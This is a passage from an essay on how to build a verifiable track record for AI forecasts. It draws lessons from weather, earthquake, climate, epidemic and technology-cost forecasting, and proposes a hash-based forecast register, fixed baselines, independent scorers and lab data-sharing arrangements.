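Old text is also scarce and often badly scanned, so a poor result might reflect a weak model instead of an unpredictable world. The Decoder reports that training on text from standard text-recognition software gave only 30% of the performance that training on human transcriptions did, for the same amount of computing. And thousands of questions about 1930 to 1955 would not be independent tests, because a great many of the answers depend on the Second World War. Using models with different cut-off dates would help with this, though each new date brings its own risk of leaks.

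### What 2030 could settle

The next large test of human forecasters comes in 2030, when another group of XPT questions resolves. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, these cover American spending on computing research, labor force participation in rich countries, software and information services' share of the American economy, climate, and disease. The participants made their forecasts in 2022, so researchers can then compare the same people's accuracy over about eight years with their accuracy over three years or less.

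A clear correlation would be the first direct evidence that skill carries over that far in subjects that include AI. A correlation near zero would be harder to interpret, because the early scores come from only 38 questions and contain much luck, which would hide a real link between early and later accuracy. The Institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about existential risk.

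Whether AGI arrives by 2030 will help distinguish some forecasters more than others. Suppose forecaster A gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, while B, with a median of 2042, gives it 15%, and C, with a median of 2050, gives it 8%. If AGI has not arrived by then, an observer who started with equal confidence in A and C should lower her confidence in A from 50% to 30%. If she were comparing B and C instead, her confidence in B should fall only from 50% to 48%.

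## How other forecasting fields built their records

Weather forecasters can check a forecast within a day, but seismologists and climate scientists have to wait at least as long as AI forecasters. They have had to build their records despite rare events, distant dates and inputs that nobody could predict.

### Weather

Meteorologists forecast the weather by measuring the present state of the atmosphere and using the laws of physics to calculate what it will do next. Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed this method at the start of the twentieth century, when there were no computers and few routine measurements. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes how slowly it became practical. A team in Princeton ran the first computer forecasts in 1950, for weather that had already happened. Forecasters in Stockholm made the first real-time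 computer forecasts in 1954, but computers were not fast enough to use the full equations until the 1970s.

Weather forecasting centres score their forecasts every day. One standard score uses the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly five kilometres up. It is the correlation between the forecast and actual departures from the normal height. Always predicting the normal height gets no credit, so the score has a baseline built in. Meteorologists call a forecast useful if it scores above 60% and highly accurate if it scores above 80%.

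Weather forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so the six-day forecast of 2015 was as accurate as the five-day forecast of 2005. Big Think quotes scientists who say a modern five-day forecast is as accurate as a one-day forecast from 1980, which is about the same rate over four decades.

Much of the gain came from knowing the starting conditions better. Forecasters estimate the current state of the atmosphere by combining a recent short-range forecast with millions of scattered measurements. The best method took more than ten years to develop, and the European weather centre adopted it in 1997. Soon afterwards, forecasts for the southern hemisphere nearly caught up with those for the northern, because forecasters had learned to make full use of satellite data, which cover both hemispheres.

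Meteorologists also learned to represent processes too small for their models to calculate directly, such as cloud formation. And they began to run each forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions. If it rains in 14 of 20 runs, the chance of rain is roughly 70%, and forecasters can check such probabilities against how often it rains.

Daily scoring helps meteorologists so much because they can trace an error to its source. The six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 was badly wrong over Europe. Researchers followed the error back along an atmospheric wave to the tropical East Pacific, where wind measurements were scarce. They reran the forecast with conditions in that region kept close to what had happened, and the error over Europe fell by about half.

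Even so, meteorologists can't forecast very far ahead. Small errors in the starting conditions grow until they overwhelm the forecast. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for severe weather, about a month for large weather patterns and about a season for unusual global circulation. After a century of work, meteorologists have a good idea of how far ahead they can forecast each kind of event, but AI forecasters do not yet have a similar idea of how far ahead they can forecast.

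### Earthquakes

Seismologists forecast how many earthquakes of each size to expect in each area over a day or several years, because nobody can say when the next large one will strike. Their field has a long history of disputed claims of success, many based on data the claimants had already seen.

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which began in California in 2007, tests models only on earthquakes that have not happened yet. It grew out of a contest in which every group had to submit its forecast before 1 January 2006, when a five-year test began. Under CSEP's rules, participants agree on the region, the range of magnitudes, the official earthquake catalogue and the scoring methods before a test begins, and neither modellers nor testers may reinterpret the observations after that (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018, *The Collaboratory for the Study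 of Earthquake Predictability*). By 2018, its four testing centres were evaluating more than 400 models and model versions.

For daily forecasts, CSEP goes further and runs the models itself. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*, describe how this worked in California. Research groups submitted their code, and the testing centre installed it and ran it every day. Every model received the same catalogue of earlier earthquakes and forecast how many earthquakes would occur in each cell of the same grid, for each magnitude step of 0.1.

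One result shows why CSEP is so strict. Researchers had combined the best model from the first contest with its rivals to make 16 hybrids. Five of these were significantly better than the original on the earthquakes of 2006 to 2010, but the researchers had also used those earthquakes to build the hybrids. *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) then tested all 16 on the following ten years, and none was significantly better. The test included only 40 earthquakes, ten of them from two clusters, so some hybrids may still be slightly better than the original. But the results for 2006 to 2010 had suggested a clear improvement.

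The largest test so far covers 11 years of daily forecasts for California and 597 earthquakes of about magnitude 4 or more. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 of 21 models were consistent with the total number of earthquakes under a test that accepts a wider range of totals because earthquakes come in clusters. Only two models passed an older test that treats earthquakes as independent.

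Every model forecast too few earthquakes on the days when the four most active sequences began. In three of those sequences, more than 80% of the models matched the daily counts over the next two weeks. Seismologists can therefore forecast aftershocks fairly well but not the large shock that sets them off. According to Schorlemmer and colleagues, during a major aftershock sequence the best models give the observed earthquakes probabilities 100 to 1,000 times as high as those from a model that ignores recent events.

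The newer models in the California test were generally more informative than the older ones. In one case the cause is clear, because two versions of a model differed only in how widely they spread the influence of past earthquakes across the map, and the version that spread it less did significantly better.

CSEP has no complete way to test models that forecast 50 years ahead, although building codes and insurance rates are based on them. One earthquake that should have been impossible under a model is enough to refute it, but strictly speaking, seismologists would have to wait the whole 50 years to confirm it. Schorlemmer and colleagues suggest testing a model's components separately and working out the shortest test that would still be informative.

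### Climate

A scientist who projected global warming in 1970 had to estimate how much greenhouse gas people would release and how the planet would respond. The planet's response depends on physics, while emissions depend on politics, technology and economic growth. A sound climate model can therefore produce a wrong projection if the emissions estimate is wrong.

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues found a way to score the models' physics separately. They compared 17 projections of average global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with measurements up to 2017 or the end of the projection. Ten were consistent with the warming that occurred, four projected too much and three too little.

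They then compared warming with forcing, which is the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences:

Implied response = 3.7 × (warming ÷ increase in forcing)

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing, so the result is the warming a doubling would cause while carbon dioxide is still rising. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

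The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen of NASA presented to the US Congress in 1988. The scenario he thought most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. But forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than it really did, mainly because Hansen had expected more methane and halocarbons (a group of industrial gases). Adjusting for that difference (1.54 divided by 1.27) reduces the overestimate to roughly 21%, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

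The method also exposes forecasts that were right partly by luck. Several models from the 1970s overestimated the warming from a given amount of greenhouse gas, because their designers assumed that the planet would warm at once and ignored the heat that the oceans slowly absorb. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. The two errors largely cancelled, so the projected temperatures looked accurate.

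The projections had an average skill score of 0.69 against a forecast of no change. Beating that baseline meant predicting warming, which was less obvious in the early 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. The 17 projections amount to far fewer than 17 independent trials, because they all concern the same planet over overlapping years. One of the four evaluators works at the NASA institute that built Hansen's model, although the team published its code and data for others to check.

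Hausfather and colleagues could separate errors in the models from errors in the assumptions about carbon dioxide only because the original scientists had published those assumptions along with their temperature projections. But by the time anyone could score these models, climate scientists had replaced nearly all of them.

### Epidemics

In April 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Dozens of research groups were already forecasting the epidemic, and the Hub gave them a common format and a public archive. By May 2022 it held over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

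Teams sent in forecasts for one, two, three and four weeks ahead. According to *Chimeric forecasting*, each team gave 23 figures for deaths and seven for cases, each with a stated chance that the true number would fall below it. Because the questions were so exact, the study could put matching ones to people on Metaculus and a similar site, and combine their judgement with the models.

From such figures an evaluator can read off ranges, such as one that should contain the result 80% of the time. The usual score penalises a range for being wide and, much more heavily, for missing. For an 80% range it is:

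Interval score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the result falls outside it

Suppose one team forecasts 900 to 1,100 deaths and another forecasts 700 to 1,300. If 1,000 people die, the teams score 200 and 600, and the lower score is better. If 1,200 people die, the narrow range misses by 100 and scores 1,200, while the wide one still scores 600. Evaluators average the results over ranges of several widths.

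Every week the Hub also combined the models into one forecast by taking the median of the teams' answers for each of the 23 or seven figures. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) found that this combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. The accuracy of single models varied by place and month, and about a third failed to beat a naive baseline. From February 2021 the Hub also tried giving more weight to models with better records (*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*).

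A model can make good central forecasts but give poor ranges around them. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) checked 22 models and three combined forecasts across 49 states, and found that some models predicted deaths well but had poor estimates of uncertainty.

*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that forecasts of cases were least reliable when case numbers were changing quickly, which is also when people needed them most. As the largest waves grew, ranges that should have contained the actual number of cases 95% of the time did so less than half the time.

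Compound growth explains much of this. If a region has 10,000 cases a week and the number grows by 30% a week, it will have about 28,600 four weeks later. If the wave turns immediately and cases fall by 30% a week, it will have about 2,400. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 12, and the latest data may fit both. Taking the median forecast helps little, because most of the models are fitted to the same recent data and miss the turn together. The Hub's millions of predictions also cover only a handful of national waves.

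### Technology costs

Like the number of transistors on a chip, the costs of many technologies have followed a steady trend. They fall by a roughly constant percentage each year, though the percentage varies from one technology to another. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used historical data on 53 technologies to work out how reliable such trends are.

One forecasting model assumes that the logarithm of a technology's cost falls by a fixed amount each year, plus or minus a random shock. Researchers tested it with hindcasts. For example, a researcher pretends to be in 1985, estimates the yearly fall from the previous few years, forecasts the cost in each later year with data, and records the errors. She then repeats the process from 1986.

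If the shocks are independent of one another, the typical size of the error is:

Typical error = K × √(t + t²/m)

K is the typical size of one year's shock, t is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is how many yearly changes the researcher used to estimate the trend. The t under the root accounts for new shocks accumulating. The estimated trend is also always slightly wrong, and t²/m accounts for the error this adds, which grows with each year ahead.

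| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 yearly changes | Typical error with 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 K | 1.0 K |
| 5 | 3.2 K | 2.5 K |
| 10 | 5.5 K | 3.9 K |
| 20 | 10.0 K | 6.3 K |

Suppose K is 0.1, or about 10% a year. A forecast for 20 years ahead that is based on five yearly changes will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. With 20 yearly changes, the factor is about 1.9. Farmer and Lafond also allow for shocks that partly carry over into the next year, which makes long-range errors larger.

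No single technology has enough history to test the formula well. But Farmer and Lafond could pool results across many technologies and forecast horizons, because the errors followed the same distribution once they adjusted each one for the size that the formula predicts. A forecaster can now attach a tested error range to a trend line for a technology that behaves like the others.

Pooling hindcasts can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because forecasts made in 1985 and 1986 for the same technology share most of their errors. To account for this, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up that relates a product's cost to the total amount produced, simulates many artificial histories in which its model is true. It then runs the same hindcasts on them and checks whether the real errors look like the simulated ones.

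These are still hindcasts, and the earthquake hybrids also looked good on past data. The sample may make the method look more accurate than it is, because a technology that never became cheaper is less likely to have decades of cost records.

### The field AI forecasting most resembles

The table compares the five fields and AI forecasting on the five tests of maturity.

| Field | Agreed targets | Resolved forecasts | Skill over a baseline | Independent scoring | Improvement through feedback |
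|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Yes | New ones every day | Yes, up to about ten days ahead | Mostly: centres score themselves, but against shared observations | Yes, about one day per decade |
| Earthquakes | Yes | Tens of thousands, but few large shocks | Yes for aftershocks, no for the shock that starts them | Yes | Yes, newer models do better |
| Climate | Yes, for global temperature | 17 projections of one planet | Yes, compared with "no change" | Partly | Slow, because each test takes decades |
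| Epidemics | Yes | Millions, but few waves | Usually for deaths, unreliable at turning points | Mostly | Some, from combining models |
| Technology costs | Yes | Many, but as hindcasts | The trend is itself the baseline | No, designers test their own methods | Better ranges, so far tested on past data |
| AI | Only for short-range questions | Few, and many depend on the same advances | Mixed | Mixed | Early signs on benchmarks |

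AI forecasting has most in common with epidemic forecasting. AI abilities, like infections, can grow exponentially for a while and then change pace within months. In both fields, people may react to a forecast in ways that change the outcome. A single surprise such as ChatGPT can also disrupt many forecasts at once, much as a new variant disrupted forecasts in every state.

Technology costs are a better guide to some of the inputs, such as the price of computing power. They also suggest how quickly confidence in a short trend should fade. METR's original trend in time horizons covered about six years. If time horizons behaved like technology costs, the formula implies that the typical error in a forecast from that trend would be nearly five times as large ten years ahead as one year ahead.

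The arrival of AGI is more like the large shock that begins an earthquake sequence. Seismologists can use records of earlier large shocks to estimate how often to expect one, but AI forecasters have no earlier arrivals of AGI to use.

AI forecasting differs from epidemic forecasting in an important way: forecasters may not get to test a corrected model. When a change in behaviour or a new variant alters how a virus spreads, epidemiologists can test their corrected model on the next wave. AI may alter the course of its own development by doing more of the research, and forecasters may be able to observe the result only once.

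Hausfather and colleagues could allow for errors in Hansen's emissions scenarios and still judge his physics, because the planet responds to a given forcing in much the same way in 2017 as in 1988. John Crox's check of the inputs to Biological Anchors took a similar approach. AI that speeds up research would undermine this method, because the same spending would produce more progress than before. A forecaster who got the inputs right and the date wrong could not easily tell whether she had misunderstood the old relationship between spending and progress or whether it had changed.

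AI forecasters also depend on data controlled by the companies they study. Earthquake modellers take their observations from a public catalogue that none of them can edit, and the Forecast Hub scored its models on deaths reported by health authorities. An AI company decides which models outsiders may test, when to publish a score and, as with METR's study of Anthropic, how much of the evidence the public may see. Sarma and colleagues think the automation of AI research is the most relevant early sign of rapid progress, and that the leading companies are best placed to measure it. They also expect each company to be reluctant to collect or share such figures alone, because competitors and regulators could use them.

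## What a track record for AI forecasting would require

Most parts of a track record exist by the end of 2026, but none of the projects described so far has all of them. A complete design needs a register of forecasts that nobody can alter, questions repeated every year over several time horizons, baselines fixed beforehand, and outside scorers who report every miss.

### A register that nobody can alter

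A forecast is worth little if its author can reword it after the event. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, has a public forecasting record going back to 2018. Each edition ends with predictions for the next twelve months, which the authors grade a year later. Of 69 graded so far, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. The authors promise never to edit the wording, but readers can't check this without an old copy.

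A register could replace this trust with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that software computes from a file. Changing one comma in the file changes the string, and nobody can work out the text from the string alone. If the register sends each day's hashes to several archives, anyone can later check that a forecast is the original.

A forecaster can also publish the hash and keep the forecast secret until the question resolves. This would suit an employee who has seen an unreleased model, or someone whose published number might affect the outcome. An outsider could work out the forecast by hashing every percentage from 0 to 100, so the forecaster first adds a long random number to the file. The register must stop people from submitting both 10% and 90% and revealing only the better one. It could allow one account per person and give the worst score to any forecast that its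 author never reveals.

Corrections should appear beside the original claims. The Forecasting Research Institute has corrected the claim of a 23% chance of rapid AI progress in the paper by Murphy and colleagues, but a copy on another site still contains the uncorrected claim.

### The same questions every year

Asking the same forecasters the same question again can show whether their views have changed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in summer 2025, and again nine months later, how AI would rank by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technologies. It reports that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The comparison leaves out new members, so they cannot have caused the rise.

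No published source gives AI's level on Silver's scale, so a forecast register should mostly repeat questions that published results can settle. It could keep the wording of about twenty questions fixed and add a changing set about new tests. Because tests become less useful over time, the organisers would ask each replacement question alongside the old one for at least a year.

### Ranges from months to ten years

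Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away. These would build a record fastest, but they cannot show how quickly accuracy fades. For that, forecasters have to predict the same quantity at several distances. If a yearly round began in January 2027, the number of resolved rounds would grow as follows:

| By January | One-year forecasts | Two-year forecasts | Five-year forecasts | Ten-year forecasts |
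|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2032 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2037 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 1 |

Even the six five-year rounds contain less evidence than they seem to, because they overlap. The 2027 and 2028 rounds, for example, share four years of events, and only two of the six cover entirely separate periods.

Setting several deadlines also helps to distinguish a forecast that expected an event too soon from one that was simply wrong. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The report marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. If the report had given probabilities for one, two and five years, it would have received credit for the direction and a penalty for the timing.

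### Baselines fixed beforehand

The starting figure that forecasters see can shape their answers. Murphy and colleagues told their panel that generative AI assisted with 2% of American work hours. A later version of the source study put the figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, which is nine times the survey's figure but just over four times the revised midpoint. An expert who expected ninefold growth would have forecast about 37% if shown the revised midpoint.

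The register should therefore store the starting figure, the version of its source, and the forecasts that simple rules such as "no change" and "the trend continues" would make. Someone has to calculate these baseline forecasts before the question opens, or it will be too easy to choose a weak baseline afterwards.

Even an honest record is hard to judge without a baseline. The State of AI Report has a full success rate of 48%, and argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because it chooses unlikely events. That may be right, but the report attached no probabilities to its predictions. A 48% success rate would be impressive if outsiders had given those events an average chance of 30%, but poor if they had given them 60%.

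### Scoring by people who made no forecasts

Eli Lifland competed in AI Digest's 2025 survey while also settling its questions and choosing the scoring method. The AI Futures Project says he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for this reason, but three of his colleagues were listed by name. Most of the answers were published numbers, which left little room for favouritism in settling them, but the choice of scoring method could still have changed the ranking.

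In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who came third, graded her own entry against answers the organisers had already settled. She found her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Using their answers was better than the grading method for her 2026 milestones, which required her to decide for herself whether AI had succeeded.

Software can settle many of the questions, as it does for the 1,000 in *ForecastBench*. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a new entrant appears on the preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 questions drawn from data series have resolved, which typically takes about ten days. The same software could settle questions about published AI scores or spending, although these questions are not about AI progress and few measures of AI change that fast. Judges who had made no forecasts would settle the rest. A panel that votes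 on the outcome of a question it has forecast, as the Institute's does on whether AGI exists, would not meet this requirement.

### Model inputs scored apart from outputs

Modellers should register their inputs as separate forecasts, along with the code that turns those inputs into a date, because scoring only the final result can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a forecast of sixfold growth in effective computation is based on computing power tripling and algorithms becoming twice as efficient. If computing power instead doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient, the sixfold forecast is right even though both inputs were wrong.

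The scorer should also rerun the code with the true inputs. If the corrected run is still wrong, the error comes from the model's structure. John Crox did something close to this for Biological Anchors, but only years after its release. Sarma and colleagues want a common record of what each leading model assumes, so researchers can find which assumptions make the models' forecasts differ.

### Every miss reported

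If a register shows only its best forecasters, readers will mistake luck for skill. If 20 people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, there is a 47% chance that at least one gets all five right. The register therefore has to publish everyone's results, including those of people who dropped out.

The track record should also list cancelled questions, such as the 2025 survey's question about persuasion, which OpenAI dropped as a risk category. If companies often drop measures that embarrass them, the list would show it.

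The State of AI Report gives a reason for every verdict and has published separate analyses of some failures. The report found that its predictions sometimes identified the right trend but the wrong company, as with one about Apple and AI that runs on the device itself.

### A complete question

In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long METR's time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year. Here is how a register could have written the question:

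| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Question | What is the longest 80% time horizon that METR will have published for any AI model by 31 December 2026? |
| Measure | METR's central estimate, in hours of skilled-human time |
| Version | Time Horizon 1.1, the task set METR introduced in January 2026, with METR's method as of 20 April; attempts that METR classes as cheating count as failures |
| Dates | Forecasts open on 20 April and close on 27 April 2026; corrections count until 31 January 2027 |
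| Source | METR's results page, which the register copies on the first and last days |
| Answer | Five figures, which the forecaster thinks the result has a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of falling below |
| Limits | Any estimate above 16 hours counts as 16; if METR gives only a lower bound, that bound is the estimate |
| Fallback | If METR changes its tasks or method, a judge who made no forecast converts new figures to the old scale, using the median ratio among models with both; with fewer than three such models, the question is void |
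| Starting value | 1.5 hours |
| Baselines | No change: 1.5 hours; doubling every 207 days: 3.5 hours; doubling every 131 days: 5.8 hours |

The two growth rates are METR's original trend and its January estimate for models since 2023. Both describe the horizon at 50% success, so the baselines assume that the 80% horizon grows equally fast over the 255 days. Each baseline also needs a range, which could run from half to twice the central figure until we can calculate a better one from past errors.

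The real survey stayed open until 11 May, and on 8 May METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. People who answered in the last few days could have seen that result.

The baselines matter even more. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, almost the same as the slower trend. If the final figure is close to 3.5 hours, both groups will have been accurate without showing any skill beyond that trend.

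The organisers could reuse this text with new dates for only a short time. At the faster rate, the horizon would rise from 3.1 hours in May 2026 to the 16-hour limit by about March 2027, so a question about the end of 2027 would need harder tasks.

### Who pays for the test and who makes the forecast

Good rules do not help if an interested party controls the measurement. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who wrote problems were not told about this arrangement, which became public only on the day OpenAI announced o3's results. The 2025 survey then gave later entrants o3's score as their starting value. Outsiders had no way to rule out that OpenAI had misused the problems, though its access does not prove that it did.

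Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style and submitted it to a public leaderboard, but the version it released was substantially different. Sarma and colleagues also cite research in which outside testers often got much lower scores than developers had reported. A forecasting question about AI scores should therefore specify a publicly released model and an independent tester, and state who funded the test.

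Forecasters have ties to AI companies and funders too. The panel run by Murphy and colleagues includes technical staff from leading AI companies, and its funders include Open Philanthropy, which has published its own timelines. Excluding company staff would remove some of the best-informed forecasters. It would be better to record each person's employer and funding, bar anyone with a stake in the outcome from deciding how questions resolve, and score the groups separately. After a few years, the scores would show whether company staff forecast better or just expect faster progress.

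### The data that laboratories keep

The hardest data to obtain are about how much AI speeds up AI research. The most useful records are AI companies' productivity figures, logs of code changes, and experiment histories, which only the companies have. METR's study of Anthropic shows that a company can at least give outsiders access.

Staff opinions are a poor substitute for measurement. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, but people may still misjudge their effect.

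Companies worry about their reputations, rivals and regulators. If only one company publishes its figures, it faces all the drawbacks while its competitors learn from them. Sarma and colleagues call this a collective action problem and suggest that companies make joint voluntary commitments or that governments arrange agreements.

One proposal is for AI companies to start recording the same indicators now, even if the data stay private at first. The indicators would include the number and length of experiments that AI agents run, the share of code the agents write, their error rates and the kinds of problems researchers give them. Companies could later pass the figures, or only totals, to regulators or a trusted consortium.

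Aggregate figures protect secrets less well than they appear to. If two companies contribute to a published average, each can use its own figure to work out the other's. If three contribute, each can work out the average of the other two.

A delay may work better, because a register needs the figures only when a question resolves. Each company could submit a hash of its monthly data and release the data a year later. Rivals would see only old information, and the company could not change the data later without detection. It could still enter false figures at the start, so an auditor would have to compare a sample with the original logs.

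### Who might do the work

Sarma and colleagues make eight recommendations, five of which concern forecasting itself: a wider range of methods, independent checks of influential models, continuing tests of AI systems, faster monitoring, and better records of automated research inside companies. To check a model, outsiders would rebuild it, vary its inputs, build competing models and look for circumstances in which its forecast fails. American science and defence research agencies and private foundations would pay for much of this.

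The review, published by RAND, recommends that several institutions share the job so that it continues if one loses its funding or independence. This is sensible, although the review names RAND among the organisations that deserve more money.

The Forecasting Research Institute is the most natural choice to keep the track record, since it already runs a panel and an automatic scoring system. Epoch AI and METR could supply measurements. None of the three should settle disputes about its own data.

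Sarma and colleagues also name two government bodies that test AI systems, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These bodies' experience and relationships with companies could help them get data. But scoring forecasts is different from testing AI systems, and a government has an interest in how its companies and policies appear.

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises research on AI's abilities and risks. It could include the register's results, but a separate group would have to collect and score the forecasts.

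The United Nations has a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members must write a yearly assessment of existing research and may add shorter briefs on subjects they choose, according to the UN's *FAQ*. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The panel covers only non-military AI and cannot make rules. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026).

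The panel could devote a brief to the record of AI forecasts without a change to its mandate, but running the register would be harder. Its current members serve three-year terms ending in February 2029, according to Minkara on the website of the UN's Washington information centre, so they could not oversee even one five-year round. The panel also lacks American support. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Without that support, the panel would struggle to get data from OpenAI or Anthropic.

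### How long a useful record would take

About 20 unrelated questions can usually separate two forecasters who differ as much as 50% and 15%, while telling a good forecaster from a lucky one takes about 100. AI questions are related, so a register needs many more. The table applies the earlier formula for correlated errors to 40 questions a year, assuming that one year's surprises tell nothing about the next year's:

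| Correlation between errors in the same year | Independent questions per year | Years to reach 20 | Years to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 3 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 11 | 52 |

Nobody has measured the correlation well. The estimate may be too optimistic, because a mistaken view of AI can last for years. It may also be too pessimistic for comparing two forecasters who answer the same questions, because some of the luck affects both and cancels out.

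Spreading questions over time helps much more than adding questions to the same round. Four quarterly rounds of ten questions would count as 21 independent questions a year if each quarter's surprises were unrelated to the others', and would reach 100 in five years. Quarters are probably not fully independent, so a useful record of short-range forecasts might take three to ten years. The first round of ten-year forecasts would not resolve until 2037.

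### If the record comes too late

Sarma and colleagues concede that if the shortest timelines are right, most of their proposals would come too late to matter. But they argue that building infrastructure that proves unnecessary is far less harmful than lacking it when it is needed. The expense is modest. Paying all 339 experts on the Institute's original panel $2,000 a year each would come to about $680,000 a year, excluding staff, prizes and the other participants.

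A register would also test the shortest timelines first, because they imply striking results within months. If those timelines are wrong, the records of the people who forecast them should start to show it within a year or two.

The organisers could also enter forecasts that people have already published, with proof of the original date. Examples include the forecasts for 2030 from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and those that Murphy and colleagues collected in 2025. Old forecasts often lack good baselines and fallback rules, but they could provide a first test of five-year forecasting in 2030, two years earlier than a round that begins in 2027 could.

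Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who face very short timelines should work more like financial traders, combining many fast signals and revising their models as data arrive. Such a system might detect a sudden change that a yearly survey would miss. But it would have no track record at first, and a government could act on a false alarm.

None of this will help much with decisions in 2027, because the first one-year round would not resolve until January 2028. Until then, governments would have to rely on older forecasts and the quarterly results.
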